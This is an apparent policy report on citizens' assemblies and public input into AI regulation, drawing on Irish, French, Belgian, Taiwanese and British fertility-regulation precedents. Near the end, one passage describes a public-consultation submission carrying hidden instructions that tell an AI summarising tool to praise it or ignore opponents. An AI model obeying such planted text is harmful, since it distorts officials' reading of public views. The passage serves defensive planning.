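The other reason is that people who accept an invitation differ from people who don't. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an example from French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. Of these volunteers, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered. The organisers therefore gave volunteers different chances of selection. For example, if graduates are half of the volunteers but should fill a third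 of the seats, each graduate gets half a non-graduate's chance. In the final group of 40, 37.5% had degrees.

Balancing works only for traits that organisers measure, and small minorities need reserved places. Belgium's organisers wanted two members from the German-speaking community, which is less than 1% of the population, and sent 200 extra letters to find them. A purely random group of 60 would have included anyone from that community only about a third of the time. But the published breakdown of members by language lists only Dutch and French speakers.

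### Ireland, France and East Belgium

A clause in Ireland's constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which made nearly all abortions illegal. Governments had avoided the subject for years. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. It spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members voted 87% to 13% against keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and backed a referendum. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the clause, and parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

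France's climate convention had a broader task and a worse outcome. President Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

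Macron's promise probably made the disappointment worse. Nobody could have kept it for 149 proposals affecting taxes, farming, housing and the constitution. Ireland's assembly faced a question that a referendum could settle, and its members knew parliament would consider their answer first.

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, made citizen deliberation permanent in 2019. A council of 24 residents, chosen by lottery for 18-month terms, decides which subjects need an assembly, so politicians can't choose only convenient ones. The council can then convene separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people, which usually meet over several weekends. Their subjects have included care work, inclusive schooling and housing. The regional parliament and the responsible minister must discuss the recommendations in public and give reasons for any they reject. It is hard to tell how far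 the recommendations have changed policy, partly because a minister can accept ideas that were already planned.

### Deliberations on AI

The table lists the main deliberations on AI whose organisers chose participants by lottery or tried to match them to the population. "Not established" means no reliable answer could be found.

| Deliberation | Members | Length | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
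| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Nine key messages | Organisers presented them to officials; no known change in policy |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 447 | One afternoon | Survey of views before and after | Talks with technology companies; a law with some similar rules |
| Ireland, on health care, September to December 2024 | 24 | Not established | A call for strong regulation | Not established |
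| United States, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | Not established | Views on Colorado's AI law | Not established |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Four days | 20 proposals | No known government response |
| European Union, ending November 2026 | About 150 | Three sessions over three months | 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one subject | The Commission received them in late November |

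Belgium held its citizens' panel while chairing meetings of EU governments. The ministry in charge, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI because it had become "an extremely hot topic". EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the members could not influence the law that mattered most. In their report, the members asked for Europe to have the power to force companies to remove AI systems from the market for misuse or breaking the rules. The EU AI Office has had a similar power since August 2026, but it comes from the text that negotiators settled before the panel began. According to a statement carried by Press Club Brussels, a gap remained between the members' concerns and the Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment.

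Taiwan's assembly came closer to a decision that was still open. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the ministry sent 200,000 text messages and brought 447 people together online to discuss false information and AI. Within a month, officials had discussed the results with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The government was also drafting an anti-fraud law that would require online platforms to disclose deepfakes in advertisements. That law took effect on 31 July 2024, according to *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). A year later the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million, about $512,000, for failing to give full information about advertisers, according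 to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025). The law clearly has some force, but the ministry claims only that the assembly's views matched the draft, not that they shaped it.

The later meetings asked for new institutions. The Swiss members wanted a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit whether companies behave ethically. Ireland's citizens' jury, a smaller version of an assembly, wanted strong laws on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). None of these groups had a regulator to advise or a government that had promised to reply. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage, after designing and running the assembly, but most of the AI meetings seem to have had little planned for that stage.

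The European panel is too recent to judge. Its members handed their recommendations to a senior commissioner on 22 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, published the next day.

AI companies have also taken part in deliberations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists forums with Meta on generative AI and another, which Microsoft and DoorDash joined, on AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries in six online dialogues during 2025. Companies can learn from these projects what people want after some thought, but they decide whether to act on it, so the projects are closer to market research than to oversight.

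More assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes an assembly drawn from all of humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, to slow the development of dangerous systems. Nobody has tried this for AI, and such an assembly would still need somebody to enforce its decisions.

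### Framing by the organisers

Organisers choose the question, the speakers and the briefing, so they can influence the answer without interfering with the vote. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that this happened in Belgium. They observed the panel and report that the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend because they worried that members had become too critical of AI. A moderator cut off a member who had asked why a session on AI and defence left out Israel's use of AI in war. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital-rights groups were absent.

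The organisers describe the same panel very differently. They say that the members chose the themes themselves and heard a wide range of views, and that a committee of experts oversaw the process and was also responsible for promoting the panel. Both descriptions may be largely accurate, since members can choose their own themes and still hear a narrow set of speakers.

Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their belief that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. These answers don't settle the dispute, because members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have heard too few people who shared those fears. A comparison group that heard different speakers could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the panel had none.

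Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed France's climate convention, found that its organisers and experts contributed a lot but left the citizens free to choose. The convention's demands also embarrassed the president who had called it, which suggests he did not control the outcome.

In an exit survey, members of the Swiss assembly rated the organising teams' neutrality between 9.4 and 10.1 out of 11. This is encouraging, but members can only judge the speakers they heard. An AI regulator that ran its own assembly would have an interest in hearing that its decisions were right, so somebody else should choose the speakers and publish any changes to the line-up.

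### Who accepts the invitation

Very few people who are invited to join a citizens' assembly volunteer. About 7% of those invited to Belgium's panel put their names forward, as did about 2.5% in Switzerland. In Taiwan, fewer than 1% of the invitations sent by text message received a valid response.

Taiwan's organisers balanced their sample by sex, age and region but had much less success with other traits. They aimed for a group in which about 54% used a computer or the internet at work, but 93% did. About 88% had at least a college degree. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said that the members mirrored the population's education and occupations, but the ministry's own figures don't support this. Such a group may be good at discussing platforms and algorithms, but it is a poor guide to what cleaners or farm workers would accept.

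Organisers can make the selection more representative. The Belgian panel sent half its letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances, because they volunteer less often, but 47% of its members still had some form of higher education, against a target of 41%. Ireland's assembly relied on a polling company that recruited people door to door. In 2018 it emerged that a recruiter had instead found seven replacement members through personal contacts. They joined after the vote on abortion, so the result stood. An assembly on a product worth billions would still need someone outside the recruiting company to check the draw.

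Low uptake can skew an assembly on AI, because the people who refuse probably think differently from those who accept. The Swiss organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they didn't know enough about it, and those people may well worry more about AI than the ones who came.

### Technical knowledge

Members of these assemblies learn something, but a short meeting doesn't make them experts. In Taiwan, the average number of correct answers on a knowledge quiz rose from 3.5 to 4.0. At a European panel on virtual worlds in 2023, Petit and Oleart saw a participant ask for a definition of the metaverse during the last working session, when the group was finalising its recommendations. The Belgian organisers left out how AI works, reasoning that citizens bring social rather than technical knowledge.

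Residents in a citizens' assembly can decide how great a risk of a power cut they would accept in return for better medicine without understanding how a model stores information. But they need to know how likely the power cut is, how sure the experts are, and what would happen if the model went offline. It would be a mistake to ask an assembly whether a particular model can escape its developer's control, because specialists struggle to answer that even with months of access.

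One result from Taiwan suggests that members can weigh a trade-off in an afternoon. Before the discussion, 83% wanted to require platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data. Afterwards, 56% did. Some members may have changed their minds after hearing that disclosure could also help people who spread false information, or give away trade secrets, but the ministry doesn't report which argument persuaded them.

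Support for halting AI systems fell much less. After an afternoon discussing arguments for and against, 83.5% of members, down from about 90%, thought the government should be able to suspend a system that broke standards on false information until somebody had reviewed and corrected it. The question concerned online platforms, and the members were unusually well educated, so the figure doesn't establish public support for a similar power over frontier models.

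### How views change

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) tested whether group discussion makes members drift towards the same opinion, become more extreme, or follow the richer and better-educated people in the room, as critics expect. It used 21 deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after discussion and record each person's view without asking the group to agree. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, it found no strong or routine sign of any of the three effects. James Fishkin, who invented the method, co-wrote the paper, but the sample is large and the test was fair.

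In 2019 Fishkin and other researchers brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend and compared them with 844 similar people who stayed at home. On the issues that divided the parties most, Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together. The comparison group matters because opinions can shift over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* also used control groups in its October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law. The Belgian and Taiwanese organisers only compared participants before and after the discussions.

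Members of citizens' assemblies on AI have generally finished more favourable towards it than they started, as happened in Belgium and Switzerland. This might worry anyone who suspects that assemblies serve to reassure the public. In Taiwan, however, the share of members who expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life rose by 9 points, while the share who expected a negative effect rose by 19. Those members seem to have left more convinced of both the benefits and the dangers.

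These findings come mostly from deliberative polls and don't fully apply to assemblies. Assembly members have to produce a common text, which gives them a reason to compromise or keep quiet that poll participants answering a private questionnaire don't have.

### The mandate

The public does not elect an assembly's members and cannot vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that an assembly with real power would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lottery. Members may also end up with different views from the public because they have spent weeks on the evidence, which makes their conclusions better informed but less representative.

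An assembly's vote can differ widely from the public's. In Ireland, 87% of assembly members voted against keeping the abortion clause unchanged, while 66% of voters in the later referendum chose to repeal it. With about 90 members voting, chance would usually explain at most 10 points of this 21-point gap. Some of the rest arose because the 87% included members who wanted to amend the clause without removing it. The remainder could be due to the extra information members received and the kind of person who volunteers.

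In that case the public agreed with the assembly's general direction. A different assembly recommended changes to the constitution's wording on family and care, but when the Irish government put its own versions to referendums in March 2024, voters rejected both by large margins. In France, Giraudet and colleagues found that the climate convention created agreement among its members but won little support from the wider public.

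An assembly's recommendation can't substitute for public consent. Ireland addressed this by holding referendums, which are impractical for an AI regulator that may have a few weeks to rule on a model. East Belgium's rule is easier to copy because it requires officials to answer the assembly in public but leaves the decision to people voters can remove. It is harder to say whether an assembly's verdict should ever bind an accountability body, and no deliberation on AI has yet tested this.

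## How public input would enter the body's decisions

A citizens' assembly takes months to organise, so an AI accountability body could not call one for every decision. It would need several kinds of public input, each used for the decisions it suits. The closest precedent is British fertility regulation, which has dealt with new technology and moral disagreement since 1990.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

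British law forbids researchers to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it six years later. No experiment could have shown that 14 days was the right limit, because the choice depended on how people weighed medical research against respect for embryos. But an inspector can establish as a matter of fact whether a particular laboratory has exceeded it.

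AI law could divide its questions the same way. Deciding which harms are intolerable and how much risk a benefit is worth requires value judgments, on which an engineer's opinion counts for no more than a nurse's. Testers should answer the factual question of whether a given model exceeds the limit.

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established risk management uses an explicit method to decide how much risk is tolerable. AI developers more often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds leave out the likelihood and severity of harm, so a judgment about acceptable risk becomes part of a technical definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers partly on whether they ask the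 public what risk is acceptable, and gives at least one developer 0% on this criterion.

### A case where the two mix

Suppose Parliament decides that a model may not raise an untrained person's chance of completing one difficult step in making a pathogen by more than five percentage points. In a hypothetical trial, 24 of 200 people complete the step with the model's help, and 16 of 200 complete it without. The four-point rise is within the limit. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the true rise could be well over the limit.

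The testers can report that range, but they can't decide from expertise alone how the body should act on it. That decision is a question of value, because it means choosing between sometimes letting a dangerous model through, if the body goes by the best estimate, and holding back many harmless ones, if it goes by the top of the range.

A model's measured marginal risk also depends on whether the comparison group, working without the model, had a search engine, last year's model or only a textbook. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines when they measure this risk.

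Whoever sets the limit should therefore also decide in advance what testers compare the model with and how they handle uncertainty. An assembly can discuss both in ordinary language, for example by asking how many harmless models it would delay to stop one dangerous one. Mixed questions that nobody foresaw will still come up, and when they do, the body should publish the assumption it made so that the next assembly can ask for a different one.

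### The consultation on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors transfer the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria from another woman. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter will pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to any children she has.

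In 2012 this was still illegal as a treatment. Ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, puts the cost at £220,000 and describes five strands:

- workshops in three cities, where about 90 people from varied backgrounds met twice
- face-to-face interviews with a representative sample of 979 people
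- two public meetings, attended by 92 people in all
- an open questionnaire, which drew 1,836 responses
- a small focus group of people affected by mitochondrial disease

A separate expert panel studied safety and effectiveness. It updated its findings in March 2013 so that ministers could read them along with the public's views (HFEA, 2013).

Most participants supported the treatment in every strand except the questionnaire, where a slight majority opposed it. Workshop participants attached conditions, such as strict regulation and a fuller assessment of safety, and the HFEA included safeguards reflecting these conditions in its advice. The HFEA agreed this advice at a meeting open to the public and sent it to the government on 28 March. On 1 July, the health minister promised draft regulations and further scrutiny by the public and Parliament (Soubry, 2013, *Mitochondria replacement*).

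Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, *Research into Policy*, 2015). The HFEA still judges every application separately. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, and eight babies had been born (HFEA, 2025).

The public advised on the ethics and scientists on the safety, elected politicians changed the law, and a regulator applies it case by case. This division of labour is a good model for AI governance. In *Evaluation of the project*, the independent evaluators Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) judged the workshops highly successful, but they also found some apathy in Cardiff, where participants doubted that their views would affect the decision.

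Haimes and Taylor (2017), in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, think admirers overrate the debate. They point out that the HFEA did not mention in its advice other ways for these women to have a healthy child, such as ordinary egg donation. The omission is serious because how safe a new treatment needs to be depends partly on the alternatives.

The HFEA tried to discuss ethics separately from safety, but participants kept linking them. Haimes and Taylor quote its admission that safety worries sometimes became "a proxy for concerns about ethical and social issues". Scientists attended only the first round of workshops, although participants still had scientific questions in the second. An AI assembly should have technical experts available throughout, even when its subject is values.

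### Which input suits which decision

The table gives one way to match public input to an AI body's decisions.

| Decision | Public input | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Citizens' assembly | A public reply, then a decision by elected politicians |
| How to word a rule | Written consultation on a draft | Published answers to the main arguments |
| How to run the body | Lay members on its board | Votes and full access to papers |
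| Whether to investigate | Complaints and petitions | An investigation, or reasons for refusing one |
| Whether to continue or lift a halt | Public hearing | Answers to the points raised |
| Whether to issue an emergency order | None beforehand | Public review afterwards |

Written consultation works best once a draft exists, because the people who will have to follow the rule can then spot mistakes in it. A hospital might notice that a proposed notice period is too short for it to replace a model safely.

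Lay members can question how the body sets its priorities and whether its staff have grown too close to companies. The law that created the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority bars doctors and embryo researchers from serving as its chair or deputy chair, and limits them to fewer than half of the other seats. An equivalent rule for the AI body would leave room for experts but prevent them from outvoting everyone else. Lay members may come to defer to the specialists they meet every month, so they should serve fixed terms.

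British consumer law has a useful model for handling complaints. Approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. An AI body could owe the same duty to groups representing patients, workers or internet users. A petition is weaker evidence, since thousands of signatures show concern but not that a model is faulty. The body should reply to petitions but not automatically open an investigation.

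Public input can also improve decisions to lift a halt. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, it published its proposed conditions and gave the public 45 days to comment. Pilots and victims' families could challenge the repairs before passengers had to rely on them. An AI body could hold a quicker hearing and take evidence from the developer, the testers and the people who had lost access to the model.

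### Emergency orders and later review

Public consultation is too slow to inform an emergency order while an official is deciding whether to sign it. The HFEA gave its advice about eight months after the first fertility workshops, whereas an AI agent attacking a hospital's network could do its damage in an afternoon. The public can still influence an emergency order beforehand, by helping to set the limits that trigger it, or after it is issued.

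The body should publish the emergency order within days, along with as many of its reasons as it safely can. If it wants a longer halt, it should hold a public hearing soon after the order expires. Once a year, a panel drawn from the latest assembly could review all the emergency orders together, along with those that officials considered and rejected. If the panel didn't review the rejected ones, the body would escape criticism for acting too rarely.

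Knowing whether a disaster followed would make it hard for reviewers to judge the original decision fairly, so they should read the evidence available on the day and record their view before learning what happened. Their verdict could not undo an expired halt order, but it could lead the body to raise or lower the threshold for issuing the next one.

### Duties that give input force

Officials can listen politely to an assembly and then do what they had already planned. Three duties would make this harder.

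The body and the responsible minister should have to reply to an assembly's report on AI by a deadline. Ninety days seems reasonable, since Soubry answered the HFEA in about three months on a subject that divided Parliament.

They should also have to give reasons for each recommendation they reject. English courts already expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously, but a body can meet that standard without answering every point. A judge could enforce the deadline and check that reasons were given, while MPs could decide whether those reasons were good.

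Finally, the assembly needs repeating, perhaps every two years. Haimes and Taylor describe research published after the 2015 law, which found that a few damaged mitochondria could carry over into the embryo and multiply, possibly defeating the purpose of the treatment. The HFEA has kept reviewing the science since then. Evidence about AI changes much faster, so the public would also need chances to reconsider its answer.

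Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has drafted a legal duty to involve the public. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which he introduced in November 2023, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. Clause 6 would require the authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" on AI's opportunities and risks, and to consult the public about how best to do this. In the Lords debate on the bill, Holmes called this probably its most important clause. He reintroduced the bill in March 2025, but Westminster Brief records no stage after its first reading. In a briefing for parliamentarians, Holmes (2026) was still asking for a legal basis for public engagement.

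The clause makes engagement compulsory, which is more than any British AI body has now. But the authority could satisfy it with a website and a yearly survey, because the clause includes no deadline, no duty to reply and no link to any decision. Ministers could also dissolve the whole authority by regulations, if both Houses agreed. A stronger clause 6 would add these duties:

- At least every two years, the authority must convene an assembly chosen by lottery to recommend limits on risk from AI.
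- Within 90 days of the assembly's report, the authority and the minister must each publish a reply, with reasons for every rejection.
- The authority must publish the evidence the assembly heard, except where this would seriously endanger security.
- If a reply is late, the minister must explain the delay to Parliament.

The fertility consultation cost £220,000, about a third of 1% of the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding. Even at several times that cost, the assembly would be a small part of a regulator's budget.

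### Organised interests and AI-written submissions

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, issued a briefing on the HFEA's questionnaire that went through the questions and suggested points to consider. The briefing was not improper, and it told people to answer in their own words. But campaigns of this kind may help explain why the questionnaire leaned against the treatment while the representative survey leaned in favour.

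When the UK government consulted again in 2014, on the draft regulations, it received 1,857 responses. According to the government, four out of five simply supported or opposed the principle, which made them little use for improving the draft. AI companies can afford to submit something more effective, such as a detailed legal analysis of every clause. The body should require respondents to disclose who paid for their work, and could pay for expert help for groups that can't afford it.

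The body should also treat public comments as a source of arguments and never count them as votes. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Many of the fakes repeated the same text, but today's models can word every submission differently, so looking for duplicates will no longer catch fake comments.

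Officials may need AI to read so many submissions, and the British government has built a tool for this. Nesta, an innovation charity, asked 144 people to examine the tool and discuss its risks. The developers accepted all the resulting recommendations, including strong protection against attempts to manipulate the model, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*. A submission could, for example, contain hidden instructions telling the model to praise it or ignore its opponents.

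Staff should also check a random sample of submissions by hand. If the tool misreads 1% of them, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one it misread. This check would reveal a widespread fault, but not one that affects only a few unusual responses. Those responses matter because an argument that appears only once may be the most useful one submitted, and a summary could easily leave it out.

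### Secrecy

An assembly that recommends risk limits seldom needs secret information, because its members can weigh a harm without knowing how an attack would work. A hearing after a halt is harder to hold in public, because the developer and the regulator may disagree about how the attack works.

The body could hold part of such a hearing in private, with lay board members who have security clearance. Afterwards, those members could say publicly whether the open part had given a fair picture. The public would have to trust them, so a judge should also be able to order the release of anything officials withheld only to avoid embarrassment.

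### What existing institutes ask the public

The US testing centre takes written comments, mostly from specialists. In January 2026 it asked for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). It sought responses from developers, security researchers, organisations that deploy agents and others, and planned to use them in voluntary guidelines (NIST, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive comments. Two industry coalitions replied from the perspective of companies that use agents (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). This is a sensible way to collect technical advice, but it doesn't show how much risk Americans would accept.

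The UK AI Security Institute describes its job as informing governments, and has no publicly known procedure for residents to influence which risks it studies. More than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, contributed to the EU AI Office's code of practice, and the AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society. But these participants mostly represent organisations, and the office has no standing assembly of ordinary residents. No reliable account of public input is available for most of the smaller institutes.

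Britons seem to want more say in decisions about AI. In a Nesta survey, 52% leaned towards requiring public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, while 20% preferred to leave the decision to experts. The survey covered government services, so opinions on frontier models may differ.

### Whether elected legislators should set the limits

Many people would object that Parliament exists to make these choices. Unlike assembly members, MPs answer to voters. A risk threshold also affects jobs, public services and national security, and only a government has to balance all of them.

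This is a good reason to give elected politicians the final decision, but not a reason to leave out the assembly. MPs rarely have several days to study one question with people from every background, and they face pressure from companies that promise investment. In the fertility case, the public was consulted first and MPs still voted on the law. Parliament hasn't yet set comparable limits for frontier AI, so an assembly would not be taking over work that MPs already do.

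In a Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Harding asked why the government had not set up a commission on AI like Warnock's (Hansard, 2026). Such a commission could produce a more carefully reasoned report than an assembly, but ministers would choose its members from among experts and public figures. It might also be slow, since Warnock's report took six years to become law. Parliament could set temporary limits while a commission worked, and ask an assembly to comment on its draft.

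A harder problem is that Parliament might never vote on an assembly's recommendation. The law could let the recommended limit take effect after six months without a vote, until Parliament decides otherwise. Many MPs would dislike giving an unelected group temporary power over a large industry, but they could end it on any sitting day by holding a vote.
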